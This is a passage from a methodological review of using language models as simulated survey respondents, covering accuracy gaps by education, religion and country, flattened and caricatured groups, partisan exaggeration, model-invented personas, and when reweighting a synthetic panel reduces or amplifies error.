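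Averaged over the ten models, the widest gap for any social trait was between Protestants and Muslims, at 0.051. Orthodox Christians also scored low, and religious people in general scored lower than non-religious people. The gap between people who live comfortably on their household income and those who find it very difficult to do so was 0.039. On a question with 11 possible answers, the model's answer is therefore about 0.4 points further off for the poorer person. Scores rose with education, with a noticeable jump at the doctorate, and were also higher for people in white-collar jobs. Women scored about 0.01 higher than men.

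These are raw differences, and educated people tend to earn more, so the education gap includes part of the income gap and vice versa. To check whether safe, middling answers from the models could explain the pattern, the researchers measured how extreme each group's answers were and scored a hypothetical model that always chose the midpoint. They concluded that answering style didn't explain the main pattern, though it might contribute to the results for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which often choose the midpoint.

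The choice of questions may matter more for the religious gap. Several questions concern gender equality and same-sex couples, and most of the models either refuse to answer them or answer in favor of equal rights. The researchers suggest that religious groups may score low because they hold conservative views on such questions. If so, the models might match religious and secular people about equally well on questions about pensions or trust in the police.

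### Western countries and the rest

The claim that models favor the West was also first based on their default answers. Durmus and colleagues found in 2023 that these answers were closer to some countries' opinions than to others' (recounted in Wang, 2026, *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*). Naming a country in the prompt changed the answers but didn't make them match that country's opinions. Tao and colleagues (2024) then compared five GPT models with data on values from 107 countries and territories. The default answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming the country improved the match for most countries, but errors remained.

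The ten commercial models show a similar pattern within Europe, agreeing most with people in Scandinavia and central Europe and least with people in some Balkan and Baltic countries. Sweden scored 0.09 higher than Bulgaria, a bigger difference than *People Are Not Just Their Countries* found for any social trait. Bulgaria's low score doesn't seem to come mainly from having fewer people in the well-matched social groups. When the researchers reweighted each country's respondents to give all the countries a similar social makeup, the differences between countries hardly shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, their standard deviation fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

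Wang's own study, from September 2026, used persona prompts. Wang gave two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, descriptions of 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey, and asked the models 42 questions. The full descriptions used 20 variables, including education, income, politics and region. For each question, Wang calculated how well the simulated country averages correlated with the real ones.

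Qwen's median correlation was −0.03 when the prompt included only the respondent's sex, age and year of birth. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, while the full description yielded 0.44. Within countries, the median correlation between simulated and real individuals was at most 0.028, compared with 0.21 for an ordinary regression on five demographic traits. Wang concludes that the models associate one set of expectations with a country's name and don't adjust it when the prompt includes more about the person.

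If this is right, a Bulgarian professor and a Bulgarian farm worker will get roughly the same simulated answers, apart from random variation. The group of Bulgarians that the model simulates least accurately may then change from question to question, much as it does under machine bias. Larger models may do better than the two Wang tested.

The study also suggests that the Western advantage depends on how accuracy is measured. The correlation between a country's real and simulated averages across the 42 questions was highest for Finland, at 0.91, and lowest for Bulgaria, at 0.69. Average error differed less between countries, ranging from 0.16 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by that measure several Western European countries fell into the less accurate group. A researcher studying how a country's answers vary from question to question might therefore trust the Finnish simulation most,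 but one estimating the level of support for a policy has little reason to prefer simulations of Western countries. Wang estimated levels much more accurately without a language model, by averaging the survey answers of neighboring countries. The typical error was 0.056, compared with 0.180 for Qwen.

Some errors that looked like missing knowledge about countries came from the prompt. Most questions gave the model a range of numbers without saying what the ends of the scale meant. Qwen put the countries in roughly the reverse order on 11 questions, and on ten of these a higher number meant less of what the question asked about. For example, the correlation was −0.82 on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. When Wang explained the endpoints in words, the country name improved the ranking on most of these reversed questions instead of making it worse. Researchers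 should therefore check the answer scale before blaming the training data when a model's estimates of a country's views are badly wrong.

### Small subgroups

The largest published subgroup errors come from Verasight, an American polling company that sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in showing that simulated ones fail. Like Argyle and colleagues, Verasight creates one persona for each real respondent, and its prompts include party and ideology. *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025) reports that in the company's first test, the simulated approval rating of Donald Trump was about 4 percentage points off overall but more than 10 points off on average within subgroups. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) adds that errors in that test reached 30 points for the smallest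 subgroups. The overall figure was fairly accurate because errors in different subgroups partly cancelled out.

Some of this error comes from sampling error in the human survey. If a subgroup has 50 respondents who split evenly, the standard error of its percentage is about 7 points. With ten respondents it is about 16 points, so much of a 30-point miss could be due to chance. A fair comparison would show how much two human samples of the same size differ. Morris and colleagues say that subgroup errors were again larger than overall errors in a second test, which included GPT-5, but don't give the figures.

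Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, found a more encouraging pattern for small groups. They compared four ways of describing respondents to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. They measured the distance between simulated and real answers for each demographic group, then sorted the groups into small, medium and large by number of respondents. The four methods came out in the same order in every size class:

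1. personas built from 80% of the questions in the same survey, tested on the remaining 20%
2. a prompt naming a single trait, such as the respondent's sex
3. personas that the model invented from its own knowledge of the group
4. personas built from the respondents of a different survey

The best method for large groups was also the best for small ones, which helps someone choosing a method. But the simulations weren't necessarily as accurate for small groups, since every method could do worse on them without changing the ranking. The first method had its biggest advantage in the small groups. Lee and colleagues also found that personas invented from the model's own knowledge did notably worse on political party than on other traits, which fits the large loss for politics in *SimBench*.

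### A Chilean study that found little difference

González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, looked for demographic bias and found almost none. They gave a model a description of each of the 1,482 respondents in a 2024 national Chilean survey, then compared its answers with the respondent's own on 16 questions about trust, politics and the economy. They compared groups using only GPT-4o-mini and scored its answers with F1, a measure of correct classification that accounts for how common each answer is.

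The model's scores showed no clear difference between men and women or between urban and rural Chileans. The only age group that stood out was people aged 45 to 59, for whom scores were about 3.4 percentage points higher than for people aged 18 to 29. Scores differed far more between questions, and were about 40 points higher on trust in political parties than on the state of the economy.

This is good evidence against a large gap by sex or area for this model and these questions. However, González-Bustamante and colleagues didn't compare people by education or socioeconomic level, the traits on which several other studies found gaps. They also caution that their scores should be supplemented with a comparison of whole distributions. A model can score well in every group by giving nearly everyone the most common answer, if that answer is the same across groups. The results don't contradict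 the findings on education and income, but they are a reason not to assume that every demographic divide produces a gap.

### Proposed causes

The usual explanation for these gaps is that people who write a lot online supply more of the training text, so models should simulate their opinions more accurately. The similarity of the base models in OpinionQA fits this explanation, since all were trained on similar snapshots of the internet. Gudiño-Rosero's 2026 thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, which reprints the Brazilian study, gives remote indigenous communities without internet access as an extreme example of people whom models may be unable to represent.

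If models simulate some groups better because those groups wrote more of the training text, they should match heavy internet users better than average and light users worse. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* made this rough check and found that the models matched both the heaviest and the lightest users better than average. This gives the explanation little support, but doesn't refute it, because time online is a poor measure of how much someone writes. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would train otherwise identical models on text from different groups and compare how accurately they simulate each group.

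Others blame the people who rate a model's answers during feedback training. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's feedback-trained models resembled the workers described in the company's paper on the method, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost none over 65. They warn that this resemblance doesn't prove the raters were the cause, because OpenAI hasn't published the data or details of the workforce behind its released models. Two of their other results also suggest that raters aren't the only cause. The base models, which were trained without raters, also matched people over 65 poorly, and a feedback-trained model from AI21 Labs leaned toward much the same groups as the base models did.

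Feedback and instruction training affect simulation accuracy, though not necessarily through the raters' opinions. *SimBench* compared 13 base models with their instruction-trained versions. The trained versions were up to 40 points better on questions where people largely agree, but worse on the questions that divide people most. This training could therefore make simulations more accurate for a group whose members agree than for one whose members disagree, even if the raters were a perfect cross-section of the public.

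Another explanation is that outsiders write much of the text about small groups, so a model asked to answer as a member of such a group may repeat what others say about it. Wang's results partly fit this explanation. Qwen ranked countries well on trust in institutions, which commentators often discuss, and poorly on how safe people feel walking after dark, which has no well-known international ranking. But the answer scale accounts for much of the difference between questions, and Wang acknowledges that the results can't separate knowledge of surveys from national stereotypes. None of these studies compared models trained on a group's own writing with models trained on outsiders' writing about it.

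Persona prompts may also contain too little information. A list of traits predicts a person's opinions better in a group that mostly agrees than in a divided one. The evidence for this cause is better because researchers can test it by changing the prompt. Lee and colleagues found that adding people's earlier answers helped small groups most. Wang also cites work by Park and colleagues (2024), who gave models long interviews or earlier survey answers from each person and found smaller gaps in accuracy between racial and ideological groups than with demographic traits alone. These results don't rule out biased training data as a cause, since more information about a person would also help correct errors that come from that data.

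### Gaps that recur

| Trait | Default agreement | With persona prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Higher for educated people in OpenAI's feedback-trained models and in ten recent models across Europe | Higher for graduates in all six Brazilian tests |
| Income | Higher for richer people in the same studies, but the reverse in older base models | Naming income lowers accuracy, direction unknown |
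| Ideology | Higher for liberals in OpenAI's feedback-trained models, higher for moderates in base models | Higher for liberals in all six Brazilian tests |
| Religion | Lower for frequent worshippers in the US and for religious people, especially Muslims, in Europe | Naming religious practice causes the largest loss, direction unknown |
| Age | Lower for Americans over 65, depends on the model in Europe | Small and inconsistent in Brazil, best for ages 45 to 59 in Chile |
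| Sex | Very small in Europe | Mixed in Brazil, no clear difference in Chile |
| Country | Higher for Western countries | Depends on the measure |

The education gap has the broadest support, appearing in the United States, Europe and Brazil, in old and new models, and under both kinds of measurement. The evidence is also fairly consistent that models trained with feedback match liberals better, but the only direct test with persona prompts is the Brazilian one. Models probably simulate religious people less accurately, especially on questions about sex and gender, though no study here shows that persona prompts work worse for devout people than for secular ones. Accuracy shows no stable pattern by age or sex, so a researcher who gives older or female respondents more weight has to check their simulated answers against real answers to similar questions.

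## Flattened and exaggerated groups

Two simulations of a group can be equally inaccurate for opposite reasons. Flattening means that the simulated answers vary too little, either within a group or between groups. Caricature means that the answers exaggerate real differences between the group and others. A model can make both errors at once by understating the variation within a group while exaggerating how it differs from other groups, although researchers sometimes present the two as competing explanations.

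Suppose a survey asks equal numbers of younger and older people how much they support a higher fuel tax, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). These answers are invented:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real younger people | 10% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 3.15 |
| Real older people | 15% | 25% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 2.85 |
| Model A, younger | 0% | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 4.00 |
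| Model A, older | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |
| Model B, younger | 0% | 5% | 80% | 15% | 0% | 3.10 |
| Model B, older | 0% | 15% | 80% | 5% | 0% | 2.90 |

Both models flatten the variation within each age group. In reality 30% of younger people oppose the tax, compared with none in Model A and 5% in Model B. But Model A widens the gap between the age groups from 0.3 points to 2, while Model B narrows it to 0.2. Someone relying on Model A would expect strong disagreement between generations, and someone relying on Model B would think that almost nobody feels strongly. The overall average is 3 in reality and in both models, so checking only that average would reveal neither error. However, any change in the mix of ages would shift Model A's average far too much.

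When simulated answers vary too little within a group, anyone who uses them to plan a real survey will also recruit too few people. The number of people needed for a given margin of error is proportional to the variance of their answers. Among younger people, that variance is 1.43 in real answers and 0.20 in Model A's, so a planner relying on Model A would recruit about a seventh of the people needed.

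### Caricature in free text

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, took their definition of caricature from writing about art. A simulation is a caricature only if readers could tell which group it depicts (individuation) and it overstates the features that set the group apart (exaggeration). A cartoonist who enlarges a politician's big nose has drawn a caricature, but one who gives the politician somebody else's nose has made a mistake. By this definition, the model that portrayed older French people as lonelier than younger ones didn't caricature them, because it reversed the real difference.

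They tested GPT-4 on free text, having it write forum comments and interview answers for 15 personas, 100 texts for each persona and topic. For comparison, it also wrote about each topic as an unspecified "person", and as each persona with no topic given. The test then has two steps:

1. For individuation, they train a classifier to distinguish the persona's texts from the unspecified person's texts on the same topic. If it can't beat chance, there is no caricature.
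2. For exaggeration, they find the words that best separate the persona's texts without a topic from the unspecified person's texts on the topic. They use these words to define a scale of meaning and place the simulated texts on it. A score of 0 means that a text resembles anyone's comment on the topic, and 1 means that it resembles the persona talking about nothing in particular.

The classifier beat chance for every persona, so the exaggeration score mainly determined which simulations counted as caricatures. Nonbinary, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had among the five highest exaggeration scores in both settings. For instance, when GPT-4 commented on computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, it focused on identity, but it stayed on topic when simulating an unspecified person. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than narrow ones, which is a reason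 to ask simulated respondents specific questions.

The test includes no human writing for comparison. Real nonbinary people might also mention identity more often than others do, so the score can't show whether GPT-4 overstates the difference. A low score doesn't rule out stereotyping either, since the simulated women scored low even though one of them posted a delighted review of her new vacuum cleaner.

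### How much a trait explains

With multiple-choice answers, researchers can compare simulated groups directly with real ones. *When Synthetic Users Fail* does this by splitting the variance of the answers into two parts:

share explained by a trait = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups).

Its stereotyping index is this share in the model's answers minus the same share in real people's answers. A positive index means the trait predicts the model's answers better than it predicts real people's answers.

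In the fuel-tax example, age explains 1.6% of the variation among real people, 83% in Model A and 5% in Model B. Model B's index is positive even though its age groups are closer together than the real ones, because the variation within them has shrunk even more. A positive index can therefore come from exaggerated differences between groups, flattening within them, or both.

The study covered ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, the latter with respondents from 63 countries. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B were given real respondents' demographic traits and answered as those people. The largest distortions involved politics. Among real Americans, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60–69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, political views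 explain about 1.5% of the variation among real Americans and up to 67% in the models' answers. The real share of people with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories, so the simulations show a political divide that hardly exists.

These are extreme cases. The median index for the American survey ranged from about 0.03 to 0.10 across the models and prompt formats. The index used only three of the ten questions, because the others have no ordered answers. Some of that could be noise, because the human share comes from the full survey while the model's share comes from about 100 respondents per question. Sorting 100 people into seven groups at random "explains" about 6% of the variation in their answers on average. A second measure, which includes the unordered questions, was also mostly positive, but small samples push it upward too.

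But noise can't explain a jump from 1.5% to 67%, and the gaps between groups confirm that some of the exaggeration is real. When Sonnet gave a single answer per respondent, its median gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real one in the American survey and 2.5 times in the international one. One question asked whether the government or people themselves should be responsible for providing for everyone. Real education groups differed by less than 5 percentage points, while simulated groups differed by 74.

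Many of these distortions don't meet Cheng and colleagues' definition of caricature, since the models often exaggerated the wrong thing. Sonnet misidentified the group with the most extreme views in 50% of American comparisons and 72% of international ones. Some of these mistakes hardly matter, because the real groups were nearly tied, but others would lead a campaign to target the wrong people.

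Larger models did no better than smaller ones. With single answers, the median index for the American survey was 0.081 for Sonnet and 0.048 for the smaller Haiku. It was 0.051 for the large Llama and 0.026 for the small one. The order was the same in the international survey.

### Always giving the most common answer

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which Bisbee and colleagues found both errors when they simulated participants in the American National Election Studies. The average answers looked realistic, but they varied less than people's answers. Regression coefficients, which measure how answers change with one trait when the others stay fixed, often differed markedly from the real ones and sometimes had the opposite sign. A researcher could get the public's average opinion nearly right and still conclude that a trait makes people more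 favorable to something when it makes them less so.

Bisbee and colleagues found that models overstate political polarization, according to *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026). The paper also cites Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), who found that models misrepresent the range of views within identity groups and reduce their members to fixed stereotypes.

Li, Li and Qiu offer an explanation for the lost variation. Suppose a share p of a group holds one of two opinions, and a model answers with that opinion with probability q. Its chance of matching a randomly chosen member is

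qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

On a question with two possible answers, a model matches more people the more often it gives the majority's answer, so it matches the most by giving that answer every time. With a 60% majority, this strategy is right 60% of the time, while giving each answer in its true proportion is right only 52% of the time. A model that follows this strategy is better at predicting individual answers, but it misrepresents how answers are distributed in the group.

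The strategy always flattens groups internally, but its effect on the gap between them depends on where their majorities lie:

| Real support in two groups | Simulated support | Real gap | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 100% and 0% | 20 points | 100 points |
| 90% and 60% | 100% and 100% | 30 points | 0 points |

A single tendency can therefore make two groups look opposed on one question and identical on another. This may be why some studies report exaggerated groups and others report flattened ones.

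It is less certain that models have this tendency. Li, Li and Qiu assume that training rewards a model for matching as many people as possible. But when a model first learns to predict text, training rewards it for putting high probability on whatever word comes next, so the best strategy is to give each opinion its true share. Their argument fits later training better, if that training rewards only the best answer. They tested GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 on abortion and unauthorized immigration, and all of them severely underrepresented minority opinions within groups. Their explanation could account for this result, but so could training text that left those opinions out.

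The wording of the prompt can also encourage models to give the most common answer. With the single-answer prompt in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, the model has to say how "this specific person" would respond, and the best guess about one person is usually the most common answer among people like them. On the American questions, running the same prompt twice changed only 1.1% of Sonnet's answers and 2.6% of Haiku's, although real people with the same traits often disagree. When the models gave a probability for each option instead, the pooled answers came much closer to the real ones. But the stereotyping index stayed positive, so the tendency to give the most common answer can't be the only cause of the exaggeration.

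### Party stereotypes and rare groups

Models seem more inclined to overuse political party than any other trait. Shor and colleagues gave models the profiles of more than 17,000 Americans and compared the models' answers to 30 policy questions with those people's real answers. They used all 30 answers to place each person on a single political scale, then measured the distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican. Of the 27 models in this comparison, 26 overstated this distance. GPT-5 mini overstated it by 94% and Gemini 2.0 Flash by 269%. The median overstatement was 120% for the small models that ran locally and 264% for the large ones.

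They attribute this to partisan stereotypes, because the models relied heavily on party and used other traits much less accurately. Always giving a group's most common answer would have the same effect. Real Republicans often disagree with their party on an issue or two, so a simulated Republican who takes the majority Republican position on all 30 issues will end up further to the right than most of them.

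A model that relies so much on party should do worst with people who don't fit their party's usual profile. Shor and colleagues say that performance deteriorates substantially for such groups, and give Black Republicans as an example. Their results for GPT-3.5 Turbo are less clear:

| Group | Respondents | Average error in support (points) | Issues with the majority on the correct side |
|---|---|---|---|
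| Everyone | 17,673 | 10.3 | 80% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 | 90% |
| All Republicans | 4,804 | 29.5 | 80% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 50% |

The model got the majority position of Black Republicans wrong on half the issues, but its average error for them was slightly smaller than for Republicans as a whole. This can happen if Black Republicans are more evenly divided, because an error of the same size will then cross 50% more often. With only 121 respondents, the survey's own estimates also have a standard error of up to 4.5 points, enough to put some close majorities in doubt. The larger problem in the table is that the model was off by nearly 30 points for all groups of Republicans.

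### A model that barely reacts to the persona

Robbani (2026) reports almost the opposite problem in *Readable, Faithful, Used*. The main experiments use Mistral-7B, a small base model, with prompts that name two traits, such as race and religion or age and party. Robbani compared the probability the model gave each answer letter with Pew survey answers from 169 groups defined by such pairs.

Replacing the entire identity in the prompt barely improved the model's predictions. If the prompt switched from a young Democrat to an older Republican, for example, the prediction should move toward the real answers of older Republicans. On average, it moved by about 0.004 on the Wasserstein distance, less than 2% of the model's total error of about 0.37. In most comparisons, the model's answers for one group were about as close to another group's real answers as to the first group's.

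Expressing the change in the prediction as a percentage of the error makes the model look even less responsive than it is, because its errors were much larger than the real differences between groups. On one question, people aged 18 to 29 and those aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, and switching the age moved the prediction by 1.7 points, or about 15% of the real gap. This is still severe flattening, but it is only one example. Across a broader set of questions, the effect varied by trait, with the change averaging 3.2% of the error but reaching 9.2% for race combined with political ideology.

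An instruction-trained version of Mistral moved slightly more, by 3.9% of its error, and more reliably in the right direction. But it was much less accurate overall, with an average error of 0.66.

Robbani also examined the base model's internal activations to test whether the model lacked information about the groups or failed to use it. Robbani compared the distances between groups in the activations with the distances between them in the survey. In the best-matching parts of the network, the correlation reached about 0.6 for age with party and for education with income, after correcting for the search through many locations. It was weakest for race with religion, at 0.21 to 0.32.

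This is the basis for calling race the weakest attribute, but it held only when the prompt contained nothing but the identity. When the prompt also included a survey question, the correlation for the pair of race and religion rose from 0.33 to 0.49 at one location that Robbani tracked throughout. The correlations for the other five pairs of traits fell, so race and religion had the highest. The result is therefore poor evidence that simulated answers are worst for racial groups.

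The model's internal activations apparently contain more information about people's opinions than its answers reflect. A simple predictor trained on those activations came 21–31% closer to the real answers than the model did. But the predictor learned mostly about the questions and hardly anything about the groups. It was almost useless for ranking groups by their opinions on a given question, and using the other groups' average real answer as the prediction for each group was more accurate.

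### Comparing the two experiments

The conflict between these results is smaller than it looks, because the experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | *When Synthetic Users Fail* | Robbani |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four chat models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mistral-7B, with a check on its instruction-trained version |
| Traits in each prompt | Seven for Americans, five in the international survey | Two |
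| Form of the answer | One written answer, or a written probability for each option | The model's probability for each answer letter |
| Effect of the group measured against | The variation in the model's own answers | The model's error |

The results conflict partly because they use different measures. Model B in the fuel-tax example would produce both results. Changing the persona's age moves its average answer by only 0.2 points, yet age explains three times as much of the variation in its answers as in real people's. So a model can have a small positive stereotyping index even if its answers barely change with the persona. But this can't explain the 67% figure or the 74-point gap between education groups, which require a model whose answers change far too much with the persona.

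The form of the answer can produce such overreactions. If a model always states its most likely answer, a small drop in its probability of "yes", from 52% to 48%, changes its answer from "yes" to "no" every time, as with the simulated voters whose majority answer was counted. The chat models' answers hardly changed from one run to the next, so small internal differences between groups could easily have become large differences in the models' written answers.

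More capable models may also respond more strongly to the persona without learning how much it should affect their answers. This would fit the rise in the stereotyping index from the smaller to the larger model in both families, and the wider party gaps that Shor and colleagues found in large models. It's still a guess, since Robbani tested the effect of changing identities only on two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. If it's right, better models may exaggerate the differences between groups instead of flattening them, and still not represent the groups accurately.

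Political traits probably matter too. The largest distortions in the chat models came from political views, and ideology was part of the pair of traits that changed Mistral's answers most. But party had much less effect on Mistral, so naming a political trait doesn't always change a model's answers much.

Neither experiment applied both measures to the same answers. Anyone testing a new panel can avoid the ambiguity by reporting the gap between groups and the variation within them separately, each alongside the real figures.

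### Biographies written by the model

Giving each simulated respondent a fuller life story might seem to solve both problems, since it would make members of a group less alike and give the model more to go on than a stereotype. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested this with about a million personas and six open models. They began with age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data, and had the models add more detail in stages:

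- The simplest personas contained only the census traits.
- The next level added facts such as income, education and occupation, which the model chose from fixed categories.
- A third level added political views, leisure interests and other subjective traits.
- The most detailed personas were free-form descriptions.

The simulated electorate moved further left as the models wrote more of the persona. With Llama 3.1 70B, the census-only personas came closest to the actual 2024 presidential result, while the Democrats won every state with the free-form personas. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections drifted the same way, even though the real results were probably in the training data. The drift also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another answered as them, so at least part of it came from the text of the personas. One other model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right.

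The same thing happened outside politics. Simulated people with more model-written detail increasingly preferred environmentally friendly cars to cheaper ones, the liberal arts to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. There were no human answers to these questions, so the results show that tastes shifted but not whether the shift was an error. The million simulated people had different life stories but much the same outlook. Their biographies also became more cheerful, with many words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and little about hardship.

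The best personas in Lee and colleagues' comparison were also detailed, so detail isn't harmful in itself, but their details came from real answers to the same survey. Problems arise when the model invents the details, because it then determines who is in the panel as well as how they answer. If it makes too many people liberal, some of the resulting skew is composition error. Researchers can check for this before asking any questions by comparing the invented incomes, education levels and political views with those of the real population.

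## When reweighting helps, does nothing or does harm

Giving an underrepresented group more weight also gives more weight to whatever the model gets wrong about it. The argument that weighting can therefore backfire, which could be called the amplification argument, has three premises:

1. The model's answers are further from the truth for some groups than for others.
2. The groups it simulates worst are the ones that gain weight.
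3. Their errors don't cancel against errors in other groups.

If all three are true, the weighted answer can be further from the truth than the unweighted one. But weighting also removes composition error, and it may remove more error than it adds.

### Splitting the pooled error

Suppose a panel contains several groups. For each group, let w be its share of the panel, W its share of the population, m the true average answer of its members, and b its response error, meaning the simulated average minus the true one. The pooled simulated answer is Σw(m + b), and the truth is ΣWm. Subtracting the truth from the simulated answer gives

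error = Σ(w − W)m + Σwb.

The sum Σ(w − W)m is the composition error. It is zero if the panel has the right proportions, and also if every group has the same true answer. The sum Σwb is the response error. Weighting the panel to match the population replaces every w with W, so the composition error disappears and the remaining error is

error after weighting = ΣWb.

A group that makes up 5% of the panel and 20% of the population now contributes four times as much response error as before.

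Tigre and Souto derive the same split with the signs reversed, and call the two parts "wrong WHO" and "wrong WHAT". They say that changing the weights leaves the response error unchanged. This is true within each group, but the pooled response error changes from Σwb to ΣWb, which can be larger, smaller or opposite in sign.

The total error can also be split as Σ(w − W)s + ΣWb, where s is a group's simulated answer. Weighting removes the first term, the composition error, and leaves the second, the response error, unchanged. Whether weighting enlarges the response error therefore depends partly on how the error is split. Its effect on the total error doesn't depend on the split, so the amplification argument has to be judged on the total.

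### When one group gains weight

Suppose a majority makes up 80% of a population and a minority the other 20%. A policy has the support of 50% of the majority and 60% of the minority, so true support is 52%. A simulated panel contains only 5% minority members. The model gets the majority exactly right, and the table shows what happens for different simulated answers from the minority:

| Simulated minority support | Pooled answer before weighting | Pooled answer after weighting | Error before | Error after |
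|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 49.5% | 48% | −2.5 | −4 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | −2 | −2 |
| 62% | 50.6% | 52.4% | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 66% | 50.8% | 53.2% | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| 75% | 51.25% | 55% | −0.75 | +3 |
| 90% | 52% | 58% | 0 | +6 |

When the model puts minority support at 62%, it is nearly right, and weighting removes most of the error. At 50%, its estimate for the minority is the same as for the majority, so weighting has no effect. At 75%, weighting makes the error four times as large. Before weighting, the panel had too few minority members, which lowered the total by 1.5 points, and overstated their support, which raised it by 0.75 points. These errors partly cancelled, leaving the total 0.75 points too low. Weighting corrects the shortage but raises the effect of the overstatement to 3 points.

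Let d be simulated minority support minus simulated majority support, in percentage points. The error is 0.05d − 2 before weighting and 0.2d − 2 after. The two errors are equal when d is 0, and equal in size but opposite in sign when 0.25d = 4, so when d is 16. Weighting therefore brings the total closer to the truth when simulated minority support is between 50% and 66%. Since the true gap is 10 points, weighting helps if the model understates the gap without eliminating or reversing it, or overstates it by less than 60%.

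If a panel has too few minority members and the model gets the majority right, weighting does harm only when the simulated gap between the groups is more than 2W / (W + w) times the true one, where W is the minority's share of the population and w is its share of the panel. If the panel has almost no minority members, the model can nearly double the gap before weighting does harm. If the panel is only slightly short of them, weighting does harm once the model overstates the gap by a few percent, though the harm is then tiny.

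For any number of groups and any pattern of errors, weighting moves the pooled answer by Σ(W − w)s. It helps if this shift is toward the truth and less than twice the original error. The researcher can calculate the shift without any human answers, and weighting can't raise or lower the error by more than that amount. The decision to weight hardly matters if the shift is 0.2 points, but if it is 5 points, the researcher needs human answers to tell whether the change is an improvement.

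In the last row of the table, the unweighted panel is exactly right by accident, and correcting its composition produces a 6-point error. The same thing can happen in human surveys, as Oh and Scheuren noted in 1983 and Bethlehem in 1988. Wildner, Bosch and Meinfelder (2026) worked out the conditions in *Calibrating Nonresponse Bias*. In one of their examples, people with headaches tend to skip a survey. Headaches become more common with age but have no overall relation to income, so the sample is too young but its average income is correct. If older people earn more, weighting by age will push the average above the true figure.

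The unweighted average in this example is correct because two errors offset each other. The sample has too few older people, but participants earn more than others of the same age, and weighting corrects only the shortage of older people. Wildner and colleagues put the tipping point where the error after weighting is as large as the original error but has the opposite sign, which happens at 66% in the table. They still generally recommend weighting, but advise researchers to consider whether each weighting variable might make the estimate worse.

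### How much errors differ between groups

If a model makes the same error about every group, reweighting does not change the response error. A model that overstates support by 8 points in every group will overstate overall support by 8 points, whatever the groups' weights. Reweighting can therefore enlarge the response error only if the model's errors differ between groups.

A good part of the error is the same in every country, so reweighting by country can't shrink or enlarge it. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) had six language models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, then compared the answers with real ones. All six models shared 58% of the variance in the errors, and 65% of that shared part, or about 38% of the total, was the same in every country. Another 21% was common to the models but varied by country, so country weights can make it better or worse. The rest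 was specific to individual models.

Accuracy can also differ widely between groups within a country. When Qi and colleagues simulated American voters in the 2020 election, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overestimated the Democratic share among Native Americans by 13.5 points but was within a point for Black voters. The first premise is therefore often true, though it accounts for only part of the error.

The errors also depend on how the researcher defines the groups. Dividing human respondents into finer weighting cells changes their weights but not their answers, whereas with simulated respondents it usually means naming more traits in the persona prompt, which can change the answers too. Li, Li and Qiu asked models about abortion using personas that named zero to four traits. With up to three traits (sex, race and education), the most common answer from GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3.1 model was that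 a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion, which about half of the real respondents chose. When the personas also named a religion, the most common answer became that the law should allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life, which 23% of the real respondents chose.

The researchers then combined the detailed personas using proper survey weights, but the two sets of answers still didn't match. Adding religion to the weighting cells to make a panel more representative may therefore introduce a response error larger than the composition error it was meant to remove. The formula still holds, but every b has to be measured again for the new cells.

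### Which groups gain weight

Whether reweighting gives badly simulated groups more weight depends on how the researcher built the panel. If the personas already follow a census, reweighting barely changes any group's share. Song and Hong compared the million invented Koreans with the population register across 204 cells of sex, age and province. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in cell shares, was 1.81 percentage points. Weighting by those cells can't move any pooled percentage by more than that, however wrong the simulated answers are. Giving people over 70 their proper share would move a result by only about 0.2 points, even if their simulated answers differed from everyone else's by 20 points.

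A panel built from a census can still have this problem, even though it needs no weighting. If the researcher in the earlier example had drawn 20% of the personas from the minority, and the model had put their support at 75%, the panel would have shown 55% without any weighting. The response error would be just as large, but the researcher would have no unweighted figure to compare with the 55%.

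The premise is more plausible when the same cause makes a group both scarce in the panel and badly simulated. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026) describes a clear case. It compared simulated Koreans with a media survey whose youngest age band covered ages 10 to 19. The persona collection had no one under 19, so all its "teens" were 19. Their simulated answers matched those of real 19-year-olds far better than those of the whole band. Giving them the whole band's weight would make 19-year-olds stand in for ten-year-olds, and improving the model's knowledge of 19-year-olds would not fix that.

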